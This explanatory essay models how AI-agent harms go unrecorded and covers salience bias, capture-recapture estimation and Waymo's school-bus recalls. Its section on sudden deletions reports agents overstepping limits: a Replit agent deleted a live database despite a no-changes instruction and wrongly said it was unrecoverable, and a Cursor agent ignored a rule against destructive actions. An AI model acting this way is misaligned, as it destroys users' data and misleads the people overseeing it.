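Suppose a system causes harms at a steady rate of λ a month. λ is the system's exposure multiplied by its harm rate, so an agent that takes 200,000 actions a month and does harm once in every 10,000 has a λ of 20. Suppose also that people eventually find a share p of the harms, after a delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of μ months. A harm that will eventually be found then has the same chance of being found in the next week, however long it has been hidden.

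Somebody looks at the record after T months. A harm that happened s months in has had T − s months to come to light, so the chance that it is known by now is p(1 − e^(−(T−s)/μ)). Multiplying this by λ and integrating over every moment from 0 to T gives

expected known harms = pλ[T − μ(1 − e^(−T/μ))].

The expression in square brackets is a number of months. It equals T if people find harms instantly, and it shrinks as the delay grows because people haven't had time to find the recent harms.

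Two hypothetical systems each cause 20 harms a month for three months. One resembles a robotaxi fleet, and the other resembles an agent that works on private records.

| | Robotaxis | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, p | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Mean detection delay, μ | 0.1 month | 6 months |
| Harms in three months | 60 | 60 |
| Known after three months | 55 | 4 |
| Found later | 2 | 14 |
| Never found | 3 | 42 |

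For the robotaxis, the bracketed term is 2.9 months, which gives 0.95 × 20 × 2.9, or about 55 known incidents. For the agent, it is 0.64 months, which gives 0.3 × 20 × 0.64, or about 4. The robotaxis have about 14 times as many known incidents, even though the two systems do equal harm.

These parameters are illustrative. Nobody has measured p for agents in general, and the few measured delays come from small samples of failures that somebody found. The next table changes the agent's parameters one at a time:

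| Change | Known at the end | Ever found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18 of 60 |
| Harms double to 40 a month | 8 | 36 of 120 |
| Detection probability rises to 0.95 | 12 | 57 of 60 |
| Mean delay falls to 0.1 month | 17 | 18 of 60 |
| The agent runs for 12 months instead of three | 41 | 72 of 240 |

Over three months, finding harms faster raises the number found more than increasing the share that will eventually be found. In the long run, that number depends only on the probability that a harm is ever detected, so 42 of an agent's 60 harms can still never be found even if the other 18 surface within days.

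Real delays are less regular than this. If the only check is an annual audit, no harms may be found for months, and then many may be found at once. Old harms can also be harder to trace than new ones because logs have been deleted.

### Clean records and sudden rises

Suppose nobody knows of any harm after one month. If the robotaxis were causing 20 independent harms a month, the chance of this would be about one in 27 million. For the agent, at the same rate, it would be 62%.

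If no harms are found in three months, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the robotaxis cause no more than about one harm a month. For the agent, the same record would rule out only rates above about 16 a month. Calculating even this limit requires values for p and μ, and a company that has no idea of either can't set a limit.

An agent's owner can also mistake better detection for more harm. Suppose the owner starts checking the agent's work more thoroughly, which raises p from 0.3 to 0.9, and at the same time installs an update that halves the number of harms. Once the count settles, the owner learns of nine harms a month instead of six, so the agent's record looks 50% worse even though the agent has become safer.

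According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), developers of the Firefox web browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. AI models had become much better at finding bugs, and Mozilla had built a system that made them test each suspected bug by running code. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, so they were already there when the monthly counts were low. These were hidden flaws rather than known harms. Mozilla credited 271 of the bugs in one release to Claude Mythos Preview and rated none of them "critical", a rating it reserves for bugs that are already public or in use by attackers.

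Epidemiologists call this problem surveillance bias. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) describes how recorded prostate cancer in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s, after doctors introduced a new blood test, and fell after a 2012 recommendation against routine screening. Deaths did not follow this pattern. The researchers recommend tracking measures that depend less on how hard doctors look, such as deaths and advanced cancers.

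For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to a robotaxi crash is a harm that people notice right away, such as the deletion of a live database. A fall in recorded deletions per million agent actions would be fairly good evidence that agents delete databases less often, but weak evidence about wrong ledger entries, which may have different causes.

### Judging a fix

Suppose the agent has run for years, people report six harms a month, and its developer releases an update to prevent further harms. Over the next three months, people will report about 18 harms if the update does nothing, and about 14 if it works perfectly, all of which happened before the update. Counts of this size commonly vary by about four through chance alone, so the developer can hardly tell from these reports whether the update worked perfectly or not at all.

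The developer can judge the update better if each report includes the date of the harm. It can then count only harms that happened after the update, and should see none if the update worked and about four if it didn't. But a partial fix would still be hard to judge. Finding 90% of the findable harms from a given day takes 2.3 times the mean delay, which is about a week for the robotaxis and nearly 14 months for the agent.

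### Lessons about old versions

AI companies don't wait 14 months before replacing a model. endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software stays available, gives these release dates for OpenAI's main models:

| Model | Released | Days until the next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 49 |
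| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 75 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | |

The dates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 match OpenAI's *Changelog* to within a day. The table leaves out smaller and specialized models. The average gap is 67 days.

If the agent in the example switched to a new model after 67 days, the old model would have caused about 44 harms. The agent's owner would know of two at the time of the switch and would learn of another 11 later. Most of the harms the owner found would therefore come to light after the agent had stopped using the model that caused them. If the robotaxis' software changed just as often, the operator would still know about 91% of the harms at each change.

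Many customers keep a model after its successor comes out, and products drop it at different times. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, four months after its release, but remained available to developers. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 both came out in August 2025. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop both on February 17, 2026, about six months after their release. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI was due to stop serving GPT-5 to developers on December 11, 2026, after 16 months.

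Using a version for longer gives people more time to learn about it. With the example's mean delay of six months, they would know of 37% of the findable harms after six months of use and 65% after 16 months. But a company that keeps an old model for this reason gives up any improvements in the new one.

Evidence about an old version is still useful if the cause of the failure lies outside the model. Kumar and colleagues describe agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behavior combines with passwords, tools, untrusted content and the authority people have given the agent. Companies often keep most of that system when they change models. Mozilla, for example, built its bug-finding system so that it could easily swap in a new model without changing the rest.

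If the refund in the earlier example went missing because two tools had confusingly similar names, a new model may make the same mistake, and renaming the tools would help with any model. If the old model tended to treat a calculation as a payment, the new one may not do so. A company that has kept the inputs can give the new model the same task several times and see whether it repeats the mistake.

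An old model's failure rate is harder to apply to a new model, which can fail more or less often even if the cause remains. A security hole the old model wrote also stays in the program until somebody repairs it, even after the model is replaced, so learning about the hole is worthwhile even if no similar model ever writes code again.

### Late harms and hidden harms

After three months, 56 of the agent's 60 harms are still unknown, but 14 of those will be found later. If reports give the dates of both the harm and its discovery, analysts can estimate how many harms are still to be found, much as actuaries estimate late insurance claims. A perfect estimate would raise the count from four to 18 and would still omit the 42 harms that are never found.

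This correction is difficult early on because harms with short delays are found first. Among the four harms known after three months, the average delay would be about 28 days, although the true average is six months. An analyst who took 28 days as the true average would conclude that nearly all the findable harms from the first month had already been found. Statistical methods can adjust for this, but not very precisely with only four cases.

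The other 42 harms will never surface, so no correction for delay can recover them. Waiting longer can't reveal how many there are either, because p and λ appear in the formula only as a product. For example, 20 harms a month with a detection probability of 30% and 600 a month with one of 1% give the same expected count at every date. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) addresses the same problem with outside information about both the number of assaults and the share that victims report.

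*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that missing cases can matter more than late ones. It compared incidents in the press-based AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file with California's DMV. The press-based reports lagged the events by an average of 170 days.

The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month. A close match was never likely because the two sources count somewhat different events, and the DMV includes collisions that no newspaper would cover. But if delays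 had been the main problem, shifting the dates should have improved the match more.

Repeated reports of the same event can sometimes reveal how much goes unreported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studies residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and Chicago. The first report of a tree shows that it is there, and the paper uses any further reports to estimate how often people report a tree once it has fallen.

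Suppose a city follows 100 reported trees for ten days each and receives 200 further reports. That is one report per tree every five days, so the first report of a fallen tree takes about five days on average. If trees stay down for ten days whether or not anyone reports them, about 14% are never reported. In the real data, people reported problems about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, even for similar incidents.

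This could work for an agent that breaks a public website, because many visitors would see the fault and could complain separately. It wouldn't work for an error in a private ledger that only one person reads, and it would miss any harm that nobody sees.

### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Another way to estimate unseen cases is to compare two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how the same reasoning applies to lists of patients, where a name on both lists is equivalent to a tagged animal in the second batch.

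Suppose a company's accountants find 40 billing errors that an agent made, and customers complain about 30. Twelve errors are on both lists. The accountants found 12 of the customers' 30, or 40%, so they presumably found about 40% of all the errors. If 40 errors are 40% of the total, the total is 100. The general formula is

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap.

The company knows of 58 different errors (40 + 30 − 12), so it should expect about 42 more that nobody has found.

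This estimate assumes that an error on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose customer service forwards some complaints to the accountants, who add ten errors they would otherwise have missed. Their list grows to 50 and the overlap to 22, so the estimate falls to 50 × 30 ÷ 22, or about 68. The estimated number of unseen errors falls from 42 to 10, even though nobody has found a new one.

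*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows how serious this can be with real data. The study used three lists of people in England with serious drug problems, from treatment services, arrests and probation, which often refer people to one another. The lists contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps between the lists perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing between models picked 927,000, which experts considered impossible. Adding a fourth list, from prisons, raised the estimate to 1.6 million.

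The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw on the press, so a widely reported failure is likely to be in both and an unreported one in neither. An estimate of unseen incidents based on their overlap would therefore be too low. Kumar and colleagues warn that the duplicates in their own overlapping sources can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

Lists can also overlap too little. If customers complain about overcharges while accountants mainly look for undercharges, few errors will be on both lists, and the estimate will be too high.

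One response is to give a range. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) proposes setting a limit on how strongly the lists could be related and calculating the results within that limit. In the original billing example, suppose that being on one list could multiply or divide the odds of being on the other by up to three. There could then be 14 to 126 unseen errors, for a total of 72 to 184. This range shows uncertainty that a single figure of 100 hides, but it depends on the limit of three, which somebody has to choose.

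Even a wide range may be wrong if some of the errors could not have appeared on either list. Suppose the agent also made 300 errors that were each too small for a customer to question, and that each appeared in both the invoice and the ledger entry, so the two agreed. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 errors with an overlap of 12, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total is 400. No test on the lists can reveal the missing 300. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that analysts have to assume how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and that the usual assumption places no restriction on the data they can observe, so those data can't prove it wrong.

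Road injuries are easier to estimate than harms from AI agents because they leave records in more than one place. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites research that found no police record for about two-thirds of road-crash injuries in Queensland, Australia. In France, police had recorded only 37.7% of casualties. Researchers could measure these gaps by comparing police data with other records of the injured. A company can't make that kind of comparison if its only record of its agent's work is the one the agent wrote.

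### What outside information adds

Estimating how many harms go unrecorded usually requires some cases with complete records. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) suggests using a set of completely reported observations alongside the incomplete ones. For agents, a random audit that checked every part of the sampled work could come close to providing such a set, provided the auditors could recognize the errors. If an audit implied that the agent caused 20 harms a month, and the ordinary record eventually contained six for each month, the company could estimate p, the share of harms eventually recorded, as 0.3.

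Without such information, the size of a harm may be unknown. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that experts give a plausible range when public data can't support even a rough figure for an AI harm. They consider a lack of evidence for even an order-of-magnitude estimate a valid finding.

Incident reports can be useful even when they can't be used to estimate a rate. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, advises against using its voluntary incident reports to determine trends, but says they can be very effective for identifying hazards. Similarly, if an investigator traces one missing refund to a badly named tool, that is reason enough to rename the tool, even if nobody knows how many other refunds went missing.

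## Whether dramatic events distort oversight

Regulators and companies usually know of more problems than their staff can fix, and which ones they choose to fix may depend on how salient, or noticeable and memorable, each failure is. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that a mental shortcut can make some risks particularly salient "whatever their actual magnitude". A robotaxi crash or a deleted database is much more salient than a missing payment in a ledger. Overseers who respond to salience instead of harm will neglect less noticeable failures even after somebody has found them.

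### Ease of recall, signals and cascades

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) calls this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because people recall common events more easily than rare ones. But fame and drama also make things easy to recall.

In one of their experiments, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants wrote down the names they could recall, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

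People make similar mistakes about real dangers. *Availability*, from Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Experience can also make people too relaxed. Tversky and Kahneman quote research on flood plains, where managers seemed to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about.

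The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that an accident can have signal value, meaning that people learn from it how likely similar or worse accidents are. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm because people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause much more because people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control. Their strong reaction is reasonable if they are right.

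Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how alarm spreads. One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State next to a chemical waste dump. A few residents say the dump is causing cancer. Others have no information of their own and assume their neighbors can't all be wrong. Someone else has doubts but keeps quiet to avoid seeming stupid or callous. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall and more believable, which leads to further alarm. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and say a salient event usually triggers it.

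Activists, companies and officials sometimes try to start a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems, but can also produce wasteful laws. They point out that the media covered industrial waste dumps heavily but rarely mentioned the danger from deer. In 1996, American drivers hit deer about 500,000 times, and 100 people died. They could identify this neglected danger only because somebody had counted the collisions.

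### Equal crashes, unequal blame

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, tested whether people judge machines more harshly than humans by describing the same crash to 259 people in China and varying only the driver. In the crash, a car suddenly changes lanes, and a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. One group read that a person was driving the delivery vehicle, and the other that it was fully automated.

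Chu and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Liu and Du, in which 325 Chinese participants read about a fatal crash of a partly automated car, caused by either the human driver or the automated system. Participants in both experiments gave ratings from 1 to 10. The table shows, in order, the average for the machine, the average for the human, and the effect size *d*, which is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

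| Rating | Liu and Du | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | 7.92 and 7.42 (*d* = 0.27) | 6.73 and 5.24 (*d* = 0.59) |
| Responsibility for causing the death | 7.90 and 7.22 (*d* = 0.36) | 6.82 and 6.08 (*d* = 0.30) |
| Negative feelings about the crash | 7.81 and 7.04 (*d* = 0.42) | 7.38 and 7.43 (*d* = −0.02) |

People blamed the machine more than the human in both experiments, but in the newer one they didn't feel worse about its crash, so emotion probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The wording may explain some of it, because the questions grouped the automated system with its manufacturer, and people may find it easier to blame a company than a person. In Liu and Du's experiment, the kind of failure also differed, because the system had malfunctioned while the human had been inattentive.

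In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) tested 206 people in the UK with six scenarios. Participants blamed the automated car more than the human driver in five of them, though the type of driver accounted for only about 4% of the variation in blame. In the sixth, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, and participants blamed the human more. The researchers suspected people expect a human to foresee this kind of danger and a machine to react faster to a sudden one. A second experiment, with 200 people, supported this explanation, although the effect was small.

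Each scenario ended in a near miss, a minor accident or an accident with injuries. In the first experiment, participants blamed the automated car more only if there was a collision. But a near miss can involve the same mistake by the car, and an engineer could learn about as much from it. If regulators react as these participants did, they will pay too little attention to near misses.

Other studies differ on how common the extra blame is. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that people often blamed machine drivers about as much as human drivers in similar roles. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed the human more than the automated system when both had made errors. However, legal training may not remove the tendency to blame machines. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich report a bias against self-driving vehicles in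 data from 967 trial judges.

Chu and colleagues ask whether extra blame might be justified, for example as reasonable skepticism about a new technology or as pressure to improve it. A robotaxi's crash can also be more informative than a person's, because every car running the same software version could repeat the mistake, whereas a person who swerves badly may just be an unusually poor driver. Two crashes that do equal harm can therefore deserve different amounts of attention.

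All this research concerns hypothetical crashes, and most of it measures blame. It suggests that people may be harsher on machines after visible harm, but not that regulators spend too much time on robotaxis. It also provides little evidence about AI agents, whose failures often cause no visible harm for people to react to.

### Three sudden deletions

Some of the best-known agent failures took seconds or minutes and are easy to describe. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose software lets people build programs by describing them, deleted a live database during a trial by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Within days, he announced that the company had begun to separate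 development databases from live ones automatically.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in April 2026. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it in nine seconds during a routine task. Rental companies lost access to their bookings and customer records during the 30-hour outage. The founder, Jer Crane, said three months of reservations were gone, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

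When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had deleted the database to fix a credential mismatch and should have asked first. It had reportedly ignored a rule against destructive actions without permission. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the written rule wasn't enough to prevent it. Mallett reports calls for better safeguards but doesn't mention any that the companies added.

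The third case is less certain. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published in September 2026, describes a developer's claim on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post is no longer there. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The deletion also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. Reddit users criticized the lack of a remote backup. Neither outlet is known to have reported a change to Claude Code.

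SC Media UK took its account from TechRadar, which took it from the post. A reader who sees both articles may think two outlets have confirmed the story, when both depend on one person's unverified claim. Kuran and Sunstein describe the same mistake among neighbors who treat one another's alarm as evidence. TechRadar called the case "a terrifying warning about AI agents" in its headline, although a single deletion can't show how often agents delete files.

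### Did deletions get faster fixes?

Replit responded quickly, but one case can't show that companies generally fix deletions faster than gradual corruption. No systematic comparison seems to exist. Making one would require knowing when companies discovered each kind of failure and when they added a safeguard, and public reports rarely include both dates.

Even if such a comparison found that deletions got faster fixes, that might be because deletions are easier to prevent. A program can detect a command that deletes a database and block it until a person approves. A backup that the agent can't reach makes most deletions reversible. Neither measure requires knowing what the user wanted. No similar rule can detect that an agent has left a payment out of a ledger.

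The comparison would also have to separate the time taken to find a failure from the time taken to fix it. Suppose a company learns of a deletion the day it happens and adds a safeguard four days later. It then discovers an error that has been in its ledger for ten months and adds a safeguard just as quickly. Measured from when each harm began, the ledger fix looks about 75 times slower, even though the company gave both problems the same priority.

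Wu's personal assistant offers a little evidence on this point. Its silent failures usually took far longer to find than to repair, so finding them was the main problem, at least for one attentive owner. Microsoft Research discussed remedies for gradual corruption in response to its own researchers' experiments with documents, so such discussion doesn't always need a dramatic incident to prompt it.

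Publicity doesn't guarantee a lasting fix for data deletions by AI agents either. PocketOS lost its database nine months after the Replit case became widely known. Replit had changed its product, but a different company's agent still had enough access to delete live data. News coverage is therefore a poor measure of how much companies have done about a problem.

### What would show that oversight is biased

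Attention to dramatic failures is excessive if it is out of proportion to both the harm they do and the information they provide. Judging whether it is out of proportion to the harm requires an estimate of the harm from quiet failures as well as dramatic ones.

Suppose a company's agents delete three databases in a year, at a cost of $50,000 each. The company also finds 200 wrong ledger entries that cost $200 each. It spends 80% of its safety staff's time on deletions. This looks proportionate, because deletions account for $150,000 of the $190,000 in known harm, or 79%. But the share depends on what the company hasn't found:

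| Assumption about wrong ledger entries | Their total cost | Deletions' share of all harm |
|---|---|---|
| The company finds all of them | $40,000 | 79% |
| It finds half, and the rest cost as much each | $80,000 | 65% |
| It finds one in 20, and the rest cost as much each | $800,000 | 16% |
| It finds one in 20, and the rest cost $10 each | $78,000 | 66% |

The company's records are the same in all four rows. If the third row is true, the company is badly neglecting its ledger, but if the fourth is true, its priorities roughly match the harm. To tell which of these is true, it needs to know both the detection probability and how harmful the hidden errors are.

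A problem's share of total harm is only a rough guide to how much staff time it should get. The amount of harm another hour of work would prevent matters more. If a day's work on access controls would stop nearly all deletions, the company should do that first and then spend most of its time on other problems, even if deletions had been its largest loss.

Measuring harm in money can also understate the case for giving severe harms priority. A company that permanently loses its customer records may have to close, but it could probably absorb the same financial loss spread over a year in small amounts. Someone who cares about the worst outcomes can reasonably spend more on preventing deletions than their average cost would justify. This argument is weaker when a backup can restore the data within hours. It also doesn't justify giving every quiet failure lower priority, because a security hole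 can go unnoticed for a year and then cause a severe loss.

The information test measures a failure by how much it should change people's minds. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new agent has a flaw that makes it delete live data in one job out of 1,000. Without the flaw, the rate is one in a million. If the agent deletes live data during its first 1,000 jobs, the probability of the flaw rises to about 99%. An immediate investigation is reasonable even if the company restores everything from a backup and loses almost nothing. The company would learn little more from a second deletion about whether the flaw exists, though it may still learn about the cause.

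Someone who reads about the deletion in the news learns much less about how often agents fail. If companies around the world give agents a billion jobs, even agents without the flaw will delete live data about 1,000 times, so there will be a story to report whether or not agents in general are dangerous. The story may still reveal a weakness that other companies can check for, such as an agent with permission to delete a live database. Similarly, the Cruise crash injured one pedestrian but exposed a software fault across the whole fleet.

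By this test, a strong reaction to the first failure of its kind isn't good evidence of bias. It would be better evidence if an agency or company kept investigating near-identical deletions after it understood the cause, while ignoring a known bookkeeping fault that did more harm. Another sign would be if a company investigated a deletion but ignored a near miss with the same cause, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests this might happen. Too little information is public about how companies use their safety staff's time to know how common either pattern is.

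### Are quiet failures minor?

Defenders of current priorities can argue that quiet failures go unnoticed because they don't matter much. A customer who lost $10,000 would probably complain, so unnoticed errors may be mostly small. Some evidence supports this. In Kraishan's experiment, quiet faults in an agent's tools had little effect on the final state of the files and accounts. Some of the failures in Wu's system resulted only in a shallow or missing digest.

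But a harm can be large in total even when each victim loses too little to notice, as with the 40-cent overcharges or the higher prices at German fuel stations. A large harm to a single victim can also stay hidden. Some of the intruders Mandiant investigated had been inside a company's network for more than a year. These examples show that quiet failures are sometimes serious, but they don't establish how serious such failures usually are.

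Nobody has a reliable count of agents' failures in most kinds of work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that researchers often disagree about how to measure how often single agents fail. They also point out that software errors surface quickly because programs can check the output. Legal work is harder to check because a qualified practitioner has to assess it. The public may know most about agents' programming mistakes partly because those are the easiest to find.

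This can mislead people even if they have no bias toward drama. A manager who sees few known ledger errors reasonably concludes that the problem is small and spends nothing on looking for more. The next year's records also contain few errors, which seems to confirm the decision. Kuran and Sunstein note that a country can come to believe its environment is clean only because the belief is widely shared. They propose an accessible scientific database to make people less dependent on popular misperceptions. That would help with waste dumps and deer if someone had already measured the risks, but a database of agent failures would be as incomplete as the manager's records if it contained only the errors that companies happened to notice.

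A company that worries too much about deletions will usually find out, because deletions are obvious and it can count them, but one that worries too little about errors in its ledger may never learn this from ordinary experience. That is a good reason to spend some money on checking the ledger, even if the manager's best guess is that hidden errors are minor. In the example above, a $5,000 check would be cheap if it could show whether the company was losing $78,000 or $800,000 a year.

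## Software recalls for robotaxis, and what AI agents have instead

Once people have found a fault and decided it matters, someone has to correct it in every copy of the system and check that the correction worked. For road vehicles in the United States, the legal process for this is a recall. AI agents have several partial substitutes, but these mostly prevent further harm and do little about the files and accounts a faulty agent has already changed.

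### How a vehicle recall works

A recall usually starts with complaints, news stories, crash reports or the manufacturer's own monitoring. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how a defects office of more than 90 people reviews this information. In 2019 the office received 75,267 consumer complaints and oversaw 966 recalls. It opened only 88 formal investigations, because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal discussions. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation and a hearing.

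A manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days of the decision. A company that is slow to decide therefore gets more time, although NHTSA can penalize one that should have decided sooner. The report describes the defect, the affected vehicles, the events that led to the decision, the remedy and the schedule. The manufacturer must also write to owners, normally within 60 days, and repair their vehicles for free. It then sends NHTSA regular progress reports.

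If the remedy or the list of affected vehicles later looks inadequate, NHTSA can open an investigation called a recall query, as Stout's *Q & A about Q’s* explains. This can lead to a new or wider recall. NHTSA tries to finish a recall query within eight months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, but it may well take longer. Motor1 reports that federal auditors sampled 35 NHTSA investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed their deadlines.

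The legal duty to recall a vehicle depends on whether it has a safety defect, which can lie in its performance or in any of its components, including software. The duty applies even when the repair is an update sent over the internet and no car goes back to a dealer. Elon Musk has called the word "recall" "anachronistic" for such updates. A company that sends out an update without announcing it may have fixed the fault, but outsiders have no description of the defect to compare with later incidents.

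### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained this in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

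The software had reached most of the fleet by mid-September. On September 22, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first event that the company later traced to the fault. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped school bus, near students getting off. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that WXIA-TV, an Atlanta television station, aired a video of a Waymo car passing a school bus that month. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only the Atlanta incident, but the agency thought others were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

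In 2024, the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who ignored the stop arm, the sign that swings out from the side of a stopped bus. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that no bus driver had told the district about Waymo's cars. After the Atlanta incident, the district reviewed its recordings and found 19 violations by late November. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

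Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that on November 20, the district's lawyer complained of five more violations since Waymo's November 5 letter about the updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving for about four hours every morning and afternoon, when the buses were busiest, but Waymo refused.

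Four days later, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall on December 2. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

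The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software. Waymo owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Without a collision, the crash reporting order didn't apply, so most of the public evidence came from cameras the district had installed to catch human drivers.

The violations continued. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, but the district's transportation director said two or three more violations followed. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

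One of these, on January 12, 2026, had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

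On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing a software fix. NHTSA wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though schools were closed for the summer for part of that time.

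Most incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't prove the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose 20 incidents happened in those two months and 40 in the following year. Two-thirds would then have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to about three. Waymo's cars were also driving roughly three times as far each week by late 2026, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

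The fix may also have corrected the fault described in the recall filing while other faults caused the same behavior. The January case suggests this, since a person's wrong answer led the car to pass the bus. A narrow description of a defect helps engineers check that they have removed it. But a child crossing the street is in the same danger whatever the cause, so NHTSA also has to ask whether the dangerous behavior has stopped.

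### Floods and construction zones

Waymo acted faster when one of its cars encountered a flooded road. On April 20, 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. That day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive when faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 driving systems. The company decided on the recall four days after the event and reported it five working days later, on May 1.

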